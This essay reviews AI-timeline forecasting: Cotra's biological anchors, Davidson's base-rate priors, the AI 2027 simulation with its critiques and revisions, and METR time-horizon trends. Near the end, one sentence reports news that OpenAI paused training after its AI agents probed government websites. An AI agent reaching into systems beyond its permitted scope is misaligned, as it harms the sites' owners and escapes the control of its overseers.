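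She used a similar argument against the genome anchor, which implied that a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only a little over $2 million to train. Nobody had managed to build one. The neural network anchors implied a cost of about $200 million, which would explain why no such model existed.

### From a requirement to a probability

Cotra projected three trends to turn the requirement into a date. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies progress in AI, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. She assumed that spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given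 result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

A simplified example for 2040 shows how to calculate a probability. Suppose the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2040, the price of computing has halved six times, so a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Spending on the largest run has doubled seven and a half times, to $181 billion. This is below the limit of 1% of the economy, which is about $380 billion in 2040 if the economy was worth $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year. The largest run can therefore use 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two and a half years from 2020, the requirement falls 256-fold by 2040, so this run achieves what would have taken about 10³³ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020.

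The remaining question is how likely it is that 10³³ FLOP is enough. Suppose that under each anchor the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere within four orders of magnitude of the median, above or below. For the medium-horizon anchor, the range then runs from about 30.5 to 38.5 orders of magnitude. The available 33 is 2.5 of the eight orders into that range, so the chance is 31%. The same calculation gives 100% for the lifetime anchor, 75% for the short horizon, 44% for the genome and zero for the rest. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives:

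0.05 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.31 ≈ 34%

This simplified model gives a 22% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra's own model gave 18%, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. In Epoch AI's summary, her model gives about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, when researchers might have found other routes to transformative AI.

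Karnofsky found this forecast the most informative one available for transformative AI, and his own median of around 2060 is not far from it.

### Which inputs matter most

The simplified model reaches a 50% probability in about 2046, six years before Cotra's, and leaves out her limits on algorithmic progress. It is still close enough to hers to show how much each input matters.

| Change to the simplified model | Year the chance reaches 50% |
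|---|---|
| No change | 2046 |
| All weight on the short-horizon anchor | 2035 |
| All weight on the medium-horizon anchor | 2044 |
| All weight on the long-horizon anchor | 2058 |
| Largest run of 2025 costs $10 billion instead of $1 billion | 2046 |
| Computation stops getting cheaper after 2025 | 2065 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 2 years | 2043 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 3 years | 2048 |
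| Algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year | 2033 |

The size of the 2025 training run makes no difference, because spending reaches its limit before the median in either case. Choosing between the short and long horizons moves the date by more than twenty years. But combining all the anchors gives almost the same date as using the medium horizon alone, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the same for Cotra's full model.

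Growth rates matter more than starting values because their effects compound. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the whole model amounted to an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and the row for 2065 shows why. Varying the rate of algorithmic progress within Cotra's range of two to three years moves the date by only five years, but the actual rate turned out to lie far outside that range.

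Cotra also made a pessimistic and an optimistic forecast, which gave 2% and 45% by 2036. The range between them shows her uncertainty better than the 18% alone. In her central model, the distribution for the computing requirement spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude, but each growth rate was a single number. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that this made the model overconfident. Matthew Barnett made a related point in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra said she had spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms.

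### Growth since 2020

Forecasters can already check Cotra's growth rates, though not yet her median. In 2025, John Crox compared the rates with Epoch AI figures that cover 2020 to 2025 and include projections of what AI companies plan to do next. Crox was mainly assessing a later simulation by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research, but most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

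According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson were close on prices and on companies' willingness to spend, so they largely foresaw the boom in data centers. They did not account for companies also training their largest models for longer. Their big mistake was to expect algorithms to become only 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Over five years, that difference alone compounds to a factor of about 65.

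Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of programs that classify images. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can directly improve their scores on a narrow benchmark but can't test improvements on a transformative task that no model can yet do.

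Halving every sixteen months means a 1.7-fold gain each year, so her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the rest came from the evidence itself. According to the retrospective, later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. That finding also makes the new figure of a threefold gain each year less certain, because the rate on today's hardest tasks may differ from the rate on a transformative task, which nobody can measure yet.

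GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. At the faster growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would increase 1.5 million times in six years, giving the largest models of 2026 roughly 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is above the median of the original lifetime anchor and a little less than two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median. At the same pace, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon median in about 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's simulation, he got AGI in 2030. Both dates require the recent pace to continue for several more years, but Cotra's limit on spending would eventually slow it.

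Cotra revised her forecast long before these comparisons. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her original model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, roughly in line with her overall view at the time. By 2022 her median was 2040. The original model had given less than a 10% chance of arrival by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

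The retrospective also claims that AI progress has ruled out an anchor based on a horizon of seconds, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found that they can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, which METR measures, with the length of the trials needed to train it, which is Cotra's horizon. If models that learned largely by predicting the next word can do hours of skilled work, then skills from short trials do carry over to long tasks, which is a reason to give the short-horizon anchor more weight.

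### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Yudkowsky rejected the approach altogether. He didn't trust the anchors, since an AI design may use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's figure is a poor guide to what the design needs. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. Engineers could build a working airplane by 1920 but not in 1900, and a trend in the efficiency of earlier machines would not have captured the change. Alexander paraphrases a further complaint from Yudkowsky in *Bio Anchors*, a repost of parts of Alexander's 2022 review, that people keep making biological estimates that put AGI about thirty years away and will still be doing so two years before the end of the world.

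The complaint about past failures has some merit. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an earlier estimate from the brain's computing power, and its date has passed without human-level AI. The spread of Cotra's anchors is also a problem for her. The lifetime and evolution anchors are both reasonable ways to estimate the computing requirement from biology, but they differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, which suggests that biology does little to narrow it down.

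Karnofsky defended the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that most of the critique attacked assumptions about how developers would build transformative AI that Cotra had explicitly declined to make. She had asked when developers could afford to train it by one expensive method that resembles current practice. If they find a better method first, transformative AI will arrive sooner. In a separate essay, he argued that biological anchors are about "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines. He agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses critics had described to him, but he still found it useful.

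This is a good answer to someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away. If a training run as large as the long-horizon anchor would probably work, and someone will be able to afford one this century, then that skeptic has to explain why nobody will do it or why it would fail. Cotra gave an 80% probability that this much computation or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might say one third. But an upper limit on the date is no evidence against a much earlier arrival, so Karnofsky's defense doesn't support the readers who took 2050 as a best guess.

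Events since 2020 have supported parts of both positions. The retrospective found no change of method as large as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict, and AI has improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra expected. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because current methods would succeed sooner than her model implied or because people would invent better ones. Current methods have since advanced faster than her model implied. Cotra's median also moved from thirty years ahead in 2020 to eighteen years ahead in 2022, so the estimates have not stayed thirty years away.

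### A base rate for AGI

A forecaster can also make an estimate without comparing AI to the brain, by asking how often long research efforts succeed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much work and computation have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign to AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

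He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at first that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1/66. The probability of sixteen more failures, which would take us to the end of 2036, is:

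65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. He replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/X. In the version he preferred, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

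P = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value was 300, which makes AGI about 50% likely within the first 300 years of effort. The chance by 2036 is then 16/379, or about 4%.

To choose X, he considered how often other ambitious technologies succeed when a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build them, and how often new technologies transform work and society. He favored values between 100 and 1,000, which put the probability of AGI by 2036 between about 9% and 1.5%. The years of failure affect the estimate much less than the choice of X. With X at 300, someone in 1956 would have expected an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020, so its absence lowers the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who puts the probability by 2036 well below 5% must therefore have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take many hundreds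 or thousands of years.

Davidson also ran versions in which the trials were proportional increases, rather than calendar years, in either the total work done by AI researchers or the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so more trials fell before 2036. His central values became 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computation. He gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and put some weight on serious research having begun only in 2000. After adjusting the weights for the failure to build AGI so far, he got 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reproduces Karnofsky's summary of the forecast, which adds 13% by 2060.

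These probabilities are much lower than Cotra's 18% by 2036 and 78% by 2100, mostly because Davidson deliberately left out almost everything people know about AI, including the existence of GPT-3 and any opinion about which problems remain. Davidson offered the result as a starting point for forecasters to update with such evidence. Without that update, and with calendar years as trials, five more years without AGI reduce the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%, even though AI improved enormously in those five years.

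One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's report, called the method useless because research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's reply to the objection about trials was that each version of his model is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total time, work or computation that AGI will take, so a forecaster can use that distribution without believing that research consists of separate attempts. The first-trial probability is harder to defend. Davidson acknowledged that it was highly subjective and that it influenced the result more than any other input.

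### One quantity instead of a list of steps

Putting a distribution over one quantity avoids several of the mistakes people make with chains of steps. Cotra's anchors are alternatives, so she adds their contributions. Splitting one anchor into two narrower ones therefore doesn't lower the total, as long as their combined weight stays the same. Better algorithms can also offset a shortfall in hardware, and she doesn't have to imagine that a long series of earlier steps succeeded.

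But a hidden common cause can still bias the forecast through the growth rates. When AI starts to look profitable, companies spend more, run their chips for longer and hire more researchers to improve algorithms. Someone who underestimates the commercial value of AI will therefore tend to set several rates too low at once, and the errors compound every year. According to the retrospective, the smaller errors in Cotra's model were all in the same direction as the large one.

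A threshold model also leaves out obstacles that a chain would list. Once computation reaches the requirement, the model counts transformative AI as having arrived, even if a war has cut off the supply of chips or a government has banned the training run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 62% chance of such derailments, and accepting their figure would reduce the simplified model's probability for 2040 from 34% to 13%.

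The greatest weakness of these estimates is their dependence on the anchor. In the simplified model, two people who agree about chips, money and algorithms can get 2035 or 2058, depending on whether they find the short or the long horizon most plausible. Davidson's answer changes sixfold when X goes from 100 to 1,000. A chain of probabilities at least requires separate judgments about robots, factories and regulation, some of which an outside expert could correct. Few people are experts on how many operations a mind requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also relied on the brain when they estimated what AGI would cost to run, so dropping it from one forecast doesn't remove it from the debate.

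## Simulations of AI research being automated

Cotra's model leaves out the help that AI could give to AI research. The best-known recent simulation that includes this help accompanies *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025. In it, an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, and AI becomes superintelligent later that year.

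In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained why such a date was plausible. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let the company use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run, so this is a lower bar than AGI. It matters for AGI because the project expects such a system to greatly speed up AI research.

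### METR's time horizons

The forecast relies on METR's 80% time horizon, a measure of how hard a task an AI system can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the system completes 80% of the time. The AI may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, people usually do better on a hard task if they have more time, but an AI system's score levels off when the task is beyond its horizon.

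In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 80% horizon, at 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon was several times longer. METR found that 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since the start of 2024. The faster rate was much less certain because few models had come out in the later period.

The trend continued over the following year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. The 50% horizon had risen from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours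 are unreliable with its current tasks; a working year is seven doublings beyond that limit.

Extending the limit is expensive, because METR must create longer tasks and pay people to do them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo worried that METR would mostly stop measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters most need to know whether growth is steady or accelerating. He also thought that the people who did METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, which complicates the trend. A reader on the forum LessWrong made the broader objection that METR's tasks are well specified and come with a way to check the answer, and that the same AI systems would have very different horizons in forecasting or graphic design.

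### From a time horizon to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. If the doubling time T stays constant, the wait is:

wait = T × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the requirement is one working year, or 2,000 hours. This is 8,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so reaching it takes 13 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, a forecast starting in March 2025 reaches the requirement after 91 months, in October 2032. If each takes three and a half months, the forecast reaches it after about 45 months, in December 2028.

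The pair used a range for nearly every input.

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | A single value |
| Required horizon, according to Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Required horizon, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
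| Lead of a company's internal models over its public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The years and months in the first three rows are working time. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if METR's tasks were like real work and METR timed the best engineers on them. He raised the horizon to ten years because real projects give less feedback than METR's tasks, and because the people METR timed were often neither top experts nor familiar with the code.

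Assuming AI didn't help with research, he gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

The simulation then adds the help from AI. It attributes half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and lets AI speed up only the algorithms. In Lifland's central case, algorithmic research starts at 1.1 times its unaided speed and reaches 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. If s is the fraction of the required progress already made, the code calculated the speed of algorithmic research, V, as:

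V = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^s

The overall speed of AI progress is the average of V and 1. Halfway to the goal, V is 3.06, so progress is about twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. With these numbers, AI's help cuts the total wait almost in half.

With the uncertain inputs drawn at random, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027, and his 80% range was October 2025 to 2039.

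### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human performance on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that people work on for up to eight hours. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to get from such a system to a superhuman coder. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

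| Gap | Lifland's median, in months | FutureSearch's median, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |

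Everything on this list must happen, as with the ten steps of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but the model adds waiting times instead of multiplying probabilities. A short gap can therefore make up for a long one, as Christiano wanted. The forecasters also gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, so if one gap is easy to cross in a simulation, the others usually are too. The last row allows for obstacles that nobody listed. These choices address much of the criticism of the ten-step estimate.

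The simulations can't establish how large the gaps are between AI's abilities and those a job requires. A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that this way of forecasting AI has a poor record because people misjudge which abilities a job requires, then discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. The reply argued that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that an AI could solve them and still be far from superhuman coding, but conceded that people once thought of chess the way they now think of coding. FutureSearch's estimate for the missing gaps was nearly three times Lifland's, and no data could settle which was better.

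Lifland's median with this method was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032. The overall medians, which also allowed for factors outside the models, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. The year in the story's title was among the most likely years in the models, but earlier than all three overall medians.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its computer code. The main target was the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time. The total time for n doublings on this curve is the sum of a geometric series:

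wait = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n increases, the wait approaches but never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The required horizon is therefore almost irrelevant, as shown by a comparison that leaves out AI's help and the other adjustments.

| Required horizon | Wait if the doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
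|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1 year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Forever | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is about eighty times Jurkovic's. The difference adds 29 months to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months on the accelerating curve.

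The starting horizon also has little effect on the forecast. Another reader lowered it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since less capable AI improves more slowly on an accelerating trend. By this rule, AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about sixteen years to double it. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the initial doubling time, which was uncertain.

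The forecast depends just as heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 8%, the curve would reach infinity after 56 months instead of 45, and at 5% it would take 90 months. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the 10% as certain in their original model, but Lifland gave it a range in a May 2025 revision.

The two sides also disagreed about whether growth should accelerate before AI helps with research. Lifland mainly argued that the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if a finite amount of progress can make AI better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such AI would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take. He also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Going from a horizon of one thousand years to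 two thousand years should therefore need less new ability than going from one minute to two, which requires many separate pieces of knowledge.

titotal doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. An AI system might also still fail more often on longer tasks even if it did better than people on all of them, in which case its horizon would be finite. Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this possibility themselves in their original forecast.

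Lifland's argument gives a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun at a 15-minute horizon. His intuition was that it would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his estimates implied for the model, he concluded that his curve accelerated too much at short horizons. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple. He still decided that the original 45% probability of acceleration had been too low.

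### The fit to past results

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. With Jurkovic's inputs, it implied that algorithmic research in 2022 had run at about 0.6 times the present unaided speed, as if researchers had been slower than people with no AI at all. Jurkovic had guessed that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The accelerating curve, combined with this error, also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

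Lifland traced much of the problem to a mistake in the code. He had meant the gain from AI, V − 1, to grow exponentially, rather than V itself. The intended formula for his central case was:

V = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^s

The correction gives 1.87 instead of 3.06 halfway to the goal. AI's help then shortens the wait by about a third rather than a half, and Lifland's median becomes nine months later. The correction also makes the accelerating curve fit the past much better and the constant doubling time fit worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the better fit was luck, since nobody had checked the model against the past before publication.

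Even a close fit would be weak evidence about the future. titotal found two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that both fit METR's eleven data points closely. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. titotal then sketched six curves that were arguably consistent with the data. Their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and didn't dispute it.

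They also conceded that a graph they had circulated was not an output of the model. It showed a single accelerating curve through METR's data, and members of the project had added new AI systems to it as they came out. New results that matched the curve therefore did not test the forecast.

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters chose by judgment, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also assumed a maximum score well above the best human's. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data, the resulting curve showed AI already close to it. Lifland replied that the benchmark's own reference solutions score about twice as high as that maximum, so a forecaster has good reason to overrule such a fit.

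The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median with the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced his probability for the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the exchange and noted that Kokotajlo had also moved his median, from 2027 to 2028.

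titotal still thought nobody should base life decisions on such a model. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defense of making the model. But the project had first picked 2027 from a personal forecast and a crude early version of the gaps method, and worked on the story and the detailed model side by side. The simulation is therefore better evidence that 2027 was compatible with its creators' other beliefs than that the data pointed to 2027.

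### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The project later described this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be thirty times as fast as the best engineer.

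The new model then tracks AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this too, it can do all the work of improving AI software. The last and most speculative part of the model estimates when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the project's nearest equivalent to AGI. In the central case, improvements in research taste alone would not produce runaway growth, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

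With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating horizons, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. AI Futures Project attributed part of the difference to each of four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
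| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from better assumptions about research. In the old model, each improvement in algorithms was no harder to find than the last, and the chips researchers need for experiments were left out. Sanders had stressed the same shortage of chips in 2023, when he argued that faster labor would not speed up AI research much.

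Acceleration remained important, since keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs but making the doubling time constant moved the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, it arrived in 2030 even without acceleration. Kokotajlo suspected this faster growth was temporary. AI companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he expected the gains to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of their training budgets.

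Lifland set his median more than a year later than the new model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He also kept a very wide range, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

### Shorter forecasts in 2026

The slowdown Kokotajlo expected did not come in the next few months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the results continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

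Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgment about what the measurements mean, not a new measurement. Assuming constant doubling times gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working year takes eleven doublings, so shortening each from 5.5 months to four saves about 16 months. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months.

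The project's next update, planned for the second quarter of 2026 but published late, relied less on time horizons. AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as its models become more capable. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

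In the simplest version, the gain (uplift minus 1) has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated it at about 4 on average, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 shortens the wait to 13 months, 1.2 lengthens it to 33, and 1.04 lengthens it to 44.

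All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He and his colleagues had tried to choose the inputs without looking at the answers, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The methods also share one simulation and many of its inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Overall, the project's forecast dates moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who published his forecasts alongside Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With his own inputs, the model gave higher probabilities for both dates.

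### How closely events have followed the story

The project also compares the real pace of AI progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. In its first-quarter 2026 update, it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story, which would put the automated coder in 2028. In the next update, it estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. It calculated that a pace of 75% would mean mid-2027, and Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028.

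Part of the change may be because the project dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the second comparison. The forecasters also now think AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they assumed when they wrote the story. This makes it harder to say how far events are behind the story.

The forecasters judged their own story's section on early 2026, which described the automation of coding, to be very accurate, but not its section on the middle of the year. In that section, China's government combined the country's AI projects and gave them priority for computing power, and the leading American company secured its systems against criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The forecasters thought neither had happened. They thought the story was roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. Their largest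 numerical error was to expect the public to pay much more attention to AI than one opinion survey found.

*AI 2027* has therefore been a better guide to the general course of events than a skeptic might have expected in April 2025. But the people who wrote the story are also judging its accuracy, and the comparison so far provides little evidence about its boldest claims. Progress in the story becomes much faster after AI automates coding, so real progress could run at 75% of the story's pace through the early chapters and then fall far behind.

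### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The forecasters had been unclear about whether they were predicting when AI would reach a milestone or when it could do so if nothing held it back. With the update planned for the second quarter of 2026, they chose to predict when it could. Their forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it.

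To get a real-world probability, a reader has to discount such a forecast for possible slowdowns, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did for derailments. For example, if the forecast gives a 50% chance of the automated coder arriving by the middle of 2028, and there is a 30% chance that regulation or voluntary restraint would delay it past that date, the probability falls to 35%.

OpenAI has paused training of its latest models over safety problems, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), so the discount is no longer only a theoretical concern. A pause of a few weeks would barely move a median that is years away, but a long pause, or a series of them across the industry, could move it a great deal. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If no company has an automated coder by 2030, someone will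 have to judge whether the model was wrong about the technology or companies could have built one sooner and chose not to.

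## How readers weigh a forecast whose author works for an AI company

Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier partly because a new AI model had impressed him. Readers can rerun his simulation with other numbers, but they can't check his impression of the model, so they have to decide how much to trust him. Kokotajlo used to work for OpenAI, and Sanders worked there when he helped write the 0.4% estimate. Some of the most widely quoted forecasts come from executives whose companies would profit from AGI.

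Some readers trust a forecast more when its author works for an AI company, because insiders see the technology first, while others trust it less because the company pays the author's salary.

### An OpenAI engineer who expected a long wait

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists both authors' credentials and forecasting records, gives Sanders's job, and includes a disclaimer that separates his views from OpenAI's. The pair wrote that they were investing their careers in AI, so they had reason to want the industry to succeed.

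Sanders's other qualifications may matter more to the paper than his employer does. He studied the minimum energy that computing requires during his doctorate in physics, though he told a commenter that this limit matters less to AGI timelines than people suppose. His forecasting record included questions such as how efficient a new type of solar cell would become and whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a given date. He credited his forecasting success mostly to common sense, time and luck, and said he mentioned it mainly so that readers wouldn't think he and his co-author were cranks.

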